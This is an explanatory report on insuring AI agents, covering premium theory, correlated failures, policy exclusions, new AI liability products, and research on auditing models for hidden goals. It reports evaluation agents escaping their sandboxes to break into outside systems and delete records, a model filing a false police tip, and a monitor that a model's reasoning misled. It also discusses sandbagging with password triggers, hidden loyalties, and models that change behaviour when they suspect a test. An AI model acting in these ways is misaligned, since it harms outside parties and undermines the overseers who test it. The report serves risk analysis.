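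### Why the agent needs a fixed role

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about how many episodes an insurer needs before trace-based prices reliably beat a flat price. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is:

Episodes needed ∝ *B*⁴ × *r*⁴ × *d* ÷ Δ²

*B* is the largest possible loss, and *r* limits the size of the measurements taken from each trace. *d* is the number of separate features the insurer must learn about. Δ measures how much information about differences in cost the traces add to the product's name. When Δ is small, the insurer needs far more data.

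A fixed role keeps *d* finite. If the insurer of a refund agent tracks ten features at each step and the agent never takes more than 20 steps, *d* is at most 200. If a general assistant required 1,000 features over 1,000 steps, *d* could be a million, and the insurer would need 5,000 times as many episodes, other things equal. If the assistant can acquire new tools and tasks at any time, *d* has no agreed limit.

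Xu and colleagues accept that software can compress a million features into a few hundred, but argue that compression doesn't define what the policy covers. A customer needs to know which activities are insured, and an adjuster needs to explain why the insurer put a trace in a particular risk group. A contract that lists the refund agent's tools, permissions and maximum payment would meet both needs.

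The theorem also assumes that all episodes come from one unchanging process. A new model breaks that assumption even if the agent's role stays the same. If the vendor replaced the model every four months, the refund agent would complete about 67,000 tasks with each version. At one costly error per 10,000 tasks, it would make only about seven costly errors per version, so the insurer would have plenty of logs but very few losses. Xu and colleagues suggest that policies state whether they cover new versions, and that insurers reassess the agent or change the premium after a major upgrade.

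An agent's log may be incomplete even if its role is fixed. A purchasing agent that secretly favours one supplier might log only ordinary, authorised orders and receive an ordinary score.

### When every client claims at once

The accumulation loading is meant to cover events such as a faulty update to a widely used model, which could give every client a bad year at once. Xu and colleagues represent this as a shared failure with probability *q*. The average claim per client is μ₀ in a normal year and μ₁ in a year with the shared failure. As the number of clients grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

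*q* × (1 − *q*) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

The number of clients doesn't appear in this expression. Adding clients reduces the variation from unrelated errors, but the insurer still doesn't know whether the shared failure will happen.

In the refund example, the accumulation loading adds $12,000 to the adjusted expected loss of $48,000. That would cover, on average, a one-in-100 chance each year of a shared failure that costs every client an extra $1.2 million. Such a failure could be 600 mistaken refunds of $2,000 each, or about 5 per cent of the agent's tasks over three weeks. Suppose unrelated errors make each client's claims vary with a standard deviation of $100,000:

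| Clients | Standard deviation from unrelated errors | From the shared failure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $119,400 | $155,700 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $119,400 | $119,800 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $119,400 | $119,400 |

All these figures are per client. Going from 100 clients to 10,000 barely reduces the uncertainty but multiplies the total bill in a bad year by 100.

An insurer with 1,000 such clients would collect $12 million a year in loadings for the shared failure, which would cost it an extra $1.2 billion. At that rate, it would need 100 years to pay for one event. It could limit each policy to $250,000 to reduce its total claims to $250 million, but each client would then bear about $1 million itself.

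Better information about each agent does not solve this. Xu and colleagues simulated an insurer with no outside capital or reinsurance. With a *λ* of 0.3, its premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8 per cent of runs, and fewer than 15 per cent of potential customers bought the policy. With a *λ* of 1.0, premiums covered these costs in 79.8 per cent of runs, but fewer customers bought at the higher price. They conclude that shared failures, like larger catastrophes, need limits, reinsurance or a public backstop.

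Trout and colleagues describe several ways a shared failure could happen. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a week because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. A refund agent built on such a model might refund anyone who complained for long enough. Security researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce. Other possible causes include an outage at one of the three companies that supply about 60 per cent of cloud computing, and a court ruling that makes many companies liable at once. Agents from different companies could also react to one another, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash.

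There is some protection, because model providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways and most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it helps less when the model keeps working and gives slightly worse answers, because nobody knows to switch.

### What an upstream exclusion leaves the buyer

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude, for now, losses from upstream failures, which are failures of the foundation model behind a vendor's agent, such as hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. No single customer can control these failures, and one of them could produce claims across an insurer's whole portfolio. Trout and colleagues think better modelling and larger cover should eventually replace the exclusion.

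Suppose the refund agent makes 20 costly errors in a year, and an adjuster attributes 12 to the underlying model, five to the retailer's instructions and three to the vendor's software. If the policy excludes the model's errors and has no deductible, the insurer pays $16,000 for the other eight and the retailer bears $24,000. Removing the excluded errors and the accumulation loading from the formula would cut the premium from $75,000 to $24,000, but the policy would mainly cover mistakes that the retailer and its vendor could have prevented.

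The retailer would have trouble recovering the rest elsewhere, because model providers' standard terms make customers responsible for checking output. A hidden goal that the model acquired in training could also count as an upstream defect, which would leave the buyer uninsured for the kind of failure it was least able to discover.

The exclusion as described also seems broader than necessary. If a model invents a return period once in 10,000 conversations, at different times for different retailers, those errors are nearly independent and an insurer can pool them. The danger is a change that affects everyone at once. An insurer could exclude only failures that hit many users of the same model within a few days, or cover them up to a lower limit. The buyer would still be covered for everyday hallucinations. The parties would need to agree on what counts as "many", and a retailer might have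 to wait to hear about other companies' losses before it knew whether its own was covered.

Any version of the exclusion would be difficult to enforce, because an adjuster would have to decide whether the model or the agent built on it caused the error. Trout and colleagues suggest that the adjuster might run the same prompt on the bare model, inspect the data used to customise it, and check which documents the agent retrieved. Even these checks may not identify the cause, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without detailed logs. They also expect few claims to be large enough to justify the full investigation. Expert fees would exceed the value of a $2,000 refund, for example.

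An aggregation clause, which determines whether related errors count as one loss or many, could matter just as much. Suppose a faulty update causes 600 mistaken refunds of $2,000 and the policy has a $10,000 deductible for each loss. The retailer recovers nothing if each refund is a separate loss, but can claim $1.19 million, subject to the limit, if they count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what connects such errors, such as a shared faulty dataset.

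### What insurers do now

Insurers are known to use only parts of these proposals. Munich Re prices narrow models from test results, and it caps and spreads its exposure to shared models. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control accumulation in AI cover with limits in the tens of millions of dollars and with exclusions, such as one for large-scale outages at model providers. They recommend a broader exclusion that would also apply to hallucinations. Pricing based on usage data from model providers is still only planned, and Xu and colleagues state that their method is not an insurance product.

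*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates an insurance market. The simulated insurer adds together expected loss, a charge for stress losses, and expenses, then multiplies the total by 2.95. It also raises prices after recent claims and during simulated market panics. The researchers chose the multiplier, so it doesn't indicate what a real insurer charges.

In November 2026, the broker Lockton was still only warning that autonomous transactions "could prompt different underwriting and pricing" as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Until insurers publish their methods, a company buying cover can ask for two quotes, one with its agent's current permissions and one with a lower spending limit. If the premiums are the same, the insurer is probably not basing the price on what the agent can do.

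## Summer to late 2026: agents that exceed their authority, and policies written for them

A lower spending limit reduces an insurer's risk only if the agent can't get around it. In summer 2026, three leading AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Insurers were soon reviewing whether their policies would cover an agent that exceeds its authority. In November, the US cyber insurer Cowbell announced a policy written for such cases.

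### What the agents did

In an early case in 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Its user was working with the agent at the time and soon noticed. The agents in the 2026 cases worked unattended, and some of the incidents took months to find.

OpenAI's agents did the most extensive documented harm. They were taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. In a 28 July update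 to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that they had used four accounts at other online services. One OpenAI team had seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in one case reaching several hundred rows of live data. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and added that one of the models had deleted records.

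Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. The same testing partner, Irregular, accidentally gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

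Anthropic's October report concerned more ordinary work. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip for the police through the page's form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

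| Incident | When it began | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion; OpenAI later had its own security alert | Hugging Face disclosed it after 5 days; OpenAI traced it to its agents after 9 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | Anthropic searched its test records | Up to about three months |
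| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic found records its first search had missed | About seven months |
| Meta's model at another company | Not disclosed in August | The press reported it and Meta confirmed it | Not disclosed in August |
| False tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic found it in its test logs | 72 days |

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

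These incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, points out that the summer's cases all arose in internal evaluations, not customer deployments. The developers had asked the models to hack something and switched off safeguards that customers normally get. The false tip is more worrying for an ordinary business, because filling in web forms is the kind of work companies give to agents.

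The delays matter to underwriters however often incidents occur. A refund agent that makes one unauthorised payment of $2,000 a day would lose $144,000 in 72 days. A long delay can also leave an incident uninsured, because many cyber policies pay only for incidents that the policyholder discovers and reports while the policy is in force.

### Intruder, employee or faulty tool

A cyber policy typically pays after a security event, such as a hacker's attack or an employee's theft of data. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, gives an example that involves neither. A company gives an AI agent permission to enter its network and repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

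An adjuster could classify that agent in several ways, depending on the policy's definitions:

| The agent counts as | Argument for this view | Difficulty for the policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder | It went into systems that nobody had told it to enter | The company itself gave it valid credentials |
| An employee | It worked for the company under the company's instructions | Most definitions of "employee" describe people |
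| A faulty tool | It is software that did the wrong thing | Cover for system failure may require an outage, and nothing stopped working |

Karthik Ramakrishnan of Armilla told Reuters that cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some losses caused by agents. He thinks the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Armilla benefits from this gap in cover because it sells a separate AI policy, but the repair agent example supports his view.

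Cyber insurance was designed for break-ins from outside, like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face. It is less clear what would protect a company whose own agent did the damage. Insurers could treat the same event as a hack under one company's policy and as a defective product under another's. In 2025, Erin Kenneally, a lawyer who founded the risk company Elchemy, asked whether a vendor's network security policy would cover customers' lawsuits over unauthorised access or data destruction by the vendor's agents (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*).

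Kenneally also says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her new company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence about AI, so she has a commercial interest in the figure. The general point is still plausible for agents, because multi-factor authentication can stop a thief with a stolen password but not software that the company itself has logged in.

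In September, AXA XL described four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and an outage at an AI provider, and warned that such losses "may not fall neatly into one category of risk". *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that AXA XL did not specify which policy would pay for each. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the analytics firm CyberCube made a grid of six families of AI event and 11 types of policy, but left all 66 squares blank for insurers to complete.

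### MSIG, QBE and Beazley in August

Claims Journal reported that by August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the wording for autonomous systems. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said that insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks by itself.

QBE took the clearest position. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy still covers the resulting losses. She called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". That would help a company whose agent let a hacker in, but not the retailer whose agent paid out $400,000 in mistaken refunds, because no conventional cyber incident occurred there.

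Beazley said that customers wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new coverage. It confirmed in September that its cyber policies cover AI, but that alone doesn't settle what counts as a cyber event.

Most insurers were clarifying their existing wording rather than adding exclusions, though some were discussing narrow ones. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many organisations. Another concerns costly decisions by an agent "acting as designed", which some insurers may classify as non-cyber events. That phrase is open to dispute, because the retailer's agent issued refunds without approval, as designed, but the retailer didn't design it to issue the wrong ones.

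### Cowbell's "AI Incident"

Cowbell's policy avoids much of this argument because it doesn't require an attacker or a security failure. It will be available to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Cowbell had already added "AI Incident" cover to Prime One, a cyber policy for larger and more complex risks (Cowbell, *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage*). The new standalone policy covers both the policyholder's own losses and claims by others.

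An "AI Incident" includes an AI tool that:

- goes beyond the scope its owner authorised
- takes a step that needed approval without getting it
- reveals data it had no permission to share
- gives wrong or unsafe answers
- does not stay within the controls set for it

It can also involve manipulation by an attacker, unstable behaviour, model drift or algorithmic discrimination. After an incident, the policy may pay to investigate it, isolate the tool, preserve evidence and correct any wrong output that has reached customers.

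Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes three losses Cowbell has in mind. In the first, an accounts payable agent misreads approval statuses and pays some invoices twice without human sign-off. One supplier then goes into liquidation, so the company can't recover all the money. Cover for this loss is an extension, because insurers have often thought cyber and crime policies a poor fit for payments that a company's own system sent voluntarily.

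The retailer would want to know whether the same cover applies to its refunds. Cowbell's heading for lost money, "Direct Transaction Loss", refers to unrecovered funds lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. That is narrower than the list of AI Incidents:

| Why the agent overpaid | Is it an AI Incident? | Does "Direct Transaction Loss" seem to apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer planted instructions in an email | Yes, manipulation | Yes |
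| The agent skipped an approval that the retailer required | Yes, it acted without approval | Yes |
| The payment software failed to enforce a $200 cap | Yes, a control failed | Yes |
| The agent misread the returns policy but stayed within its limits | Probably, as inaccurate output | Doubtful |

If the $400,000 was made up of 2,000 refunds of $200 each, and the agent was allowed to make refunds of that size, the retailer could have an AI Incident and still not recover the money. The full policy may be more generous than the summary, but a buyer should check this before relying on the coverage.

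The policyholder's instructions therefore help determine what the insurer covers. Precise written limits make an agent safer and claims easier to prove, whereas a retailer that tells its agent to "use good judgement" will struggle to prove that the agent exceeded its authorised scope. In the case of Anthropic's false tip, Bot Mutiny quotes the company's report as explaining that Claude was not to submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A policyholder in the same position would probably have to rely on another part of the trigger, such as inaccurate output.

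Cowbell's second example is a quoting agent that enters a loop, repeatedly launches more agents and sends customers wrong prices. The policy separately covers the resulting usage charges. If the agent started one task at 10 pm and the number of new tasks doubled every half-hour, at $2 per task, the bill would reach about $16,000 by 4 am and $262,000 by 6 am. A working spending cap of $500 would stop the loop at about 1.30 am. The policy also covers "LLMjacking", in which outsiders use stolen credentials to run up AI charges on the company's account.

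In the third example, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue the bookkeeping firm over penalties and interest. The claims Cowbell names concern discrimination, copyright and trademarks, bodily injury and property damage, none of which covers a tax penalty. Cowbell presents the case as one the policy addresses, and its list is not complete, so cover for clients' financial losses is presumably elsewhere in the wording, and a bookkeeper would be wise to look for it.

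To underwrite the policy, Cowbell rates how well a company monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls govern them. But Hinton points out that an applicant could truthfully list controls that turn out to be switched off when an incident happens, as some of Anthropic's were during its tests. Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means state regulators have not approved its prices and wording, and state guarantee funds don't protect the buyer if the insurer fails. The announcement didn't give a price or a coverage limit.

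### Conduct rather than motive

Cowbell's trigger depends mainly on what the agent did, not why. Suppose a purchasing agent needs approval for any order above $10,000 and places a $50,000 order without asking. It may have misread the limit, followed instructions hidden in a supplier's email, or secretly favoured that supplier. In every case, it acted without required approval, so the loss can qualify. The adjuster can establish this from the order and the approval rule, without determining which explanation is right.

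That is fortunate, because even developers find motives difficult to establish. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. About six weeks later, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. If a payout had depended on motive, the decision to pay might have changed between the two reports. A small business's adjuster would have had much less evidence than Anthropic, which had access to the models' inner workings.

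A conduct trigger may therefore cover some losses from a hidden goal, even though the policy never mentions one. This benefits the buyer but leaves the insurer with a kind of silent cover, which the policy was meant to end, because none of Cowbell's three underwriting ratings measures the chance that an agent has a hidden goal. The general AI exclusions also apply regardless of motive, since the harm need only be "attributable to" generative AI, as Fenwick describes the ISO wording.

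However, the company has a claim only if the hidden goal makes the agent break a rule or produce a visible error. Suppose the purchasing agent places 500 orders of $5,000 with its favoured supplier, each 4 per cent more expensive than a rival's offer. The company loses about $96,000, but every order is accurate and within the agent's authority. The company could claim only if it discovered the pattern and the agent's instructions contained a rule that it broke, such as a duty to accept the cheapest suitable offer.

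### Harbor's monitoring and insurance

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that announced $10 million in funding in October, tries to stop such rule-breaking before it causes losses. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor lists every agent a company runs and measures each one's risk, then measures it again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change. It also checks each decision against the company's own rules and blocks any decision that breaks them. Harbor insures the remaining risk and, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), wants to back that insurance with its own money.

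| | Cowbell | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Small and medium-sized US businesses | Banks, insurers and other regulated companies in the US, Europe and Latin America |
| Before a loss | Rates the company's monitoring, controls and the agent's authority | Checks every decision and blocks those that break the company's rules |
| After a loss | Pays for listed costs and claims after an "AI Incident" | Insures the remaining risk, on terms it has not announced |

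Constant checking addresses a weakness in annual policies, since a vendor may replace an agent's model several times before renewal. Harbor also has a reason to block carefully, because it would bear some of the cost of what it misses. But if Harbor wrongly stopped 0.5 per cent of a retailer's 200,000 annual refunds, 1,000 customers would wait for money they were owed, and the retailer might ask for looser rules.

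How well blocking works depends on how precise the rules are and what the monitor reads. Payment software can enforce "no refund above $200" without interpretation, but "no unreasonable refund" requires judgement. Anthropic tested a monitor on the transcript from one of its four incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when researchers removed it, according to Hinton. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the monitor to classify its conduct as acceptable. Harbor hasn't published comparable results for its checks.

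Harbor's blocks and rules would miss the 500 slightly overpriced orders unless the company had set a rule on price comparison. Harbor's announcement left out the limits and exclusions of its financial protection and the name of any insurer behind it, so a bank can't yet compare that protection with Cowbell's.

### Exclusions for intended and dishonest acts

Even when an agent's conduct triggers a policy, an exclusion may apply. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured expected or intended, and many professional policies exclude dishonest or criminal acts. These exclusions prevent a company from cheating its customers and having its insurer cover the loss. They assume that whoever acted deliberately is the policyholder or someone who works for it, but an agent that knowingly ignores its instructions is neither.

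| Who acted deliberately | Likely effect of the exclusion |
|---|---|
| A director tells the agent to overcharge customers | The insurer can refuse to pay |
| A junior employee secretly does the same | The company may keep its cover if the directors didn't know, depending on the wording |
| An outsider manipulates the agent | The exclusion should not apply, because the company intended nothing |
| The agent acts against everyone's instructions | Unsettled, though the usual wording doesn't seem to apply |

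The closest precedents concern employees. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company was sued for negligently hiring and supervising a man who had abused a child. His acts were deliberate, but the California Supreme Court held that the claim could still count as an accident under the company's liability policy, because the company itself had only been careless. A retailer accused of supervising its AI agent badly could make the same argument.

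An insurer might reply that software is not a separate person, so an agent's acts are its owner's acts. Air Canada's case suggests this reply is weak, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's words but found negligent misrepresentation, not fraud. A company can be responsible for an agent's act without having intended it. The insurer could instead treat the agent as an employee, since some policies exclude dishonest acts by "any insured", a term that often includes employees. But a policyholder could object that the insurer can't call the agent an employee to apply an exclusion after denying that it is one when the agent exceeds its access.

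The dispute would then turn to what "deliberate" means for software. According to OpenAI, one of its agents wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. In an employee's diary, that would look like an admission, but an agent's written reasoning is doubtful evidence of intent for either side. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

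A company's knowledge of a problem is easier to prove than its agent's motive, and probably more damaging to its insurance claim. Suppose a retailer's logs show that its agent skipped the approval step three times in March, and the retailer leaves it running. If the agent skips the step again in April and loses $400,000, the insurer could argue that the retailer expected the loss, or that it failed to disclose a known problem when it bought the policy. The first argument may fail, since being careless about a risk is usually not the same as expecting harm, but the second could succeed regardless of the agent's motive.

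Courts have had little chance to answer these questions. Cowbell's new policy is not yet in force, so no court can have interpreted it, and there doesn't seem to be a ruling on whether an AI agent can commit a "dishonest act" under older wordings. In July, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said there was no leading case even on the general AI exclusions.

Rather than wait for a court to rule, a company could ask its insurer to state in the policy that an AI tool is not an insured, and that the tool's acts count as intended or dishonest only if a senior manager ordered or knew about them. The insurer might charge more for this clause, because it would knowingly be covering agents that act against their owners' wishes.

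## 2025 to December 2026: whether the assessments can find hidden goals

An insurer that agrees to pay when an agent acts against its owner's wishes needs some idea of how often that will happen, and so does a buyer who relies on a certificate. In 2025 and 2026, researchers planted secret goals in models and had auditors look for them. The auditors often failed, even with more access than an underwriter normally gets.

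### What the assessors examine

Underwriters and certifiers mostly work from documents, test results and logs. Each would give them a different chance of catching a purchasing agent that secretly favours one supplier:

| Evidence | What it could reveal about the agent |
|---|---|
| Policies and risk assessments | Whether the vendor has considered the possibility |
| Outputs in tests | A poor choice of supplier, if the agent treats a test order like a real one |
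| Tool calls in tests | Orders outside the agent's authority, but not bad bargains within it |
| Logs of real work | A pattern of overpriced orders, if the log includes rival offers and somebody compares them |

Trout and colleagues count scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and conceals them, among the ways agents can fail. AIUC-1, the standard published by the lead author's employer, doesn't seem to test for it. According to CompliancePoint's list of the controls, outside experts must test every three months for harmful or out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations and unsafe tool calls. The list includes "deception" as a harmful output, alongside angry responses and offensive content, so the term probably means misleading statements to users. A tester can catch those by comparing what the agent tells a customer with the facts. A later version of the standard could add tests for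 scheming.

AIUC-1 also requires outside tests of any other high-risk outputs that a vendor's risk taxonomy defines, so a vendor could have its agent tested for hidden goals by adding them to the taxonomy. But few vendors have a reason to volunteer for a test that they might fail and their competitors can skip. The standard also calls for a repository of interpretability reports, which describe attempts to understand a model's inner workings. A vendor that rents its model could presumably file whatever the model's developer has published.

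The test scores that Trout and colleagues would use for pricing measure only visible behaviour, as do the benchmarks they cite, on which models have become steadily more helpful, harmless and honest. They propose mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system altogether. A purchasing agent that secretly favours one supplier is far too small a problem for those measures, and the ordinary tests aren't designed to find it.

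### What 5,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose a tester picks 5,000 tasks at random from a refund agent's normal work, and the agent makes no costly error on any of them. The rule of thumb for clean tests puts the limit on the true failure rate at 0.06 per cent. The rule comes from finding the rate *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)^5,000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5,000) ≈ 0.06%

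An agent that handles 200,000 tasks a year could therefore make as many as 120 costly errors and still be consistent with the test results. At $2,000 each, those errors would cost $240,000, six times the expected loss in the earlier pricing example. The most likely loss is much lower, but an underwriter can't rule out $240,000 from the test results alone.

The calculation requires a random sample of real work, and a set of attacks isn't one. Testers choose attacks they expect to cause trouble, so an agent may fail them far more often than it fails ordinary tasks. Attacks can also miss the condition that would reveal a hidden goal. If an agent favours a particular supplier and the testers use invented company names, the agent could pass every test, whether they run 5,000 or five million.

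A worse problem arises if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose it misbehaves only when it takes a task for real work, and it never mistakes real work for a test. Then the only useful tests are those that fool it:

| Share of tests the agent takes for real work | Useful tests out of 5,000 | 95% limit on the failure rate | Possible failures in 200,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 120 |
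| 50% | 2,500 | 0.12% | 240 |
| 4% | 200 | 1.5% | 3,000 |
| 0% | 0 | None | 200,000 |

The tester doesn't know which row applies. The first row would also apply to an agent that suspected a test everywhere, including in its real work, because it would behave the same way in tests and in real work. So measuring how often models suspect a test during assessments is of limited use without the same measure from their work for real customers.

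### Audits of models with planted goals

The best-known experiment is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the software that scores its answers during training, and not to admit doing so. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model. Their methods included questioning it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools.

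Three of the four teams found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. An underwriter usually lacks the data too. The retailer rents its agent from a vendor, the vendor often rents the model from a developer, and the developer has little reason to show its training data to either of them, let alone to their insurers.

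In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, question each one and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

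| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that starts many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tool works by having the model continue a text, in which it may reveal what it has learned to hide in conversation. The tool doesn't need access to the model's internals, so outsiders may be able to use it, although many commercial services offer only the chat format. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It reached 86.6 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from examples and had the stronger training, its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared.

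Haiku is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. But ten guesses per run is generous. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden goal, so the experiment did not measure how often an auditor would report one that wasn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include honest models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and classifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

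When the auditors trained a model on a single correct answer from the test, every sandbagger recovered its full ability. Some honest models improved too, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove sandbagging rather than to detect it. The training is practical when the test has a right answer, but it is harder to apply to a choice between suppliers, where the developer may not know which one the agent should have picked.

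False accusations matter because most agents are presumably honest. Suppose that one agent in 100 has a hidden goal, and that an audit catches 58 per cent of these but also flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 agents:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| No hidden goal | 99 | 891 | 990 |

About 19 of every 20 flagged agents would have no hidden goal, and their vendors would be angry. An agent that passed would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of having a hidden goal, down from 1 per cent before the audit. That might justify halving the part of the premium that covers hidden goals. But the 1 per cent starting figure is invented, and no underwriter has a real figure to use instead.

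It is also unclear how well planted goals represent those that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues think accidental sandbaggers could be easier to catch, because a model that reasons about its strategy may write it down. Such models could also be harder to catch if they adapt to the auditor's methods.

### Models that notice the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

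A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the tests were useless. Anthropic has a measure closer to what an underwriter needs. Its investigators used interpretability tools on transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge model scored how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's, the score was high enough to mean that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice.

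The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the premium would be far too low if awareness stopped the model from taking money during testing, but would hardly be affected if awareness only made the model slightly more polite.

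Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An agent that mistook a retailer's customers for part of a test might be careless with their money, and its test results would then make it look worse than an agent that knew the customers were real.

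### A model that works for its grader

A model can mislead a certifier without an elaborate plan if it has learned to do whatever gets a good score. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader rewards some answers over others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically.

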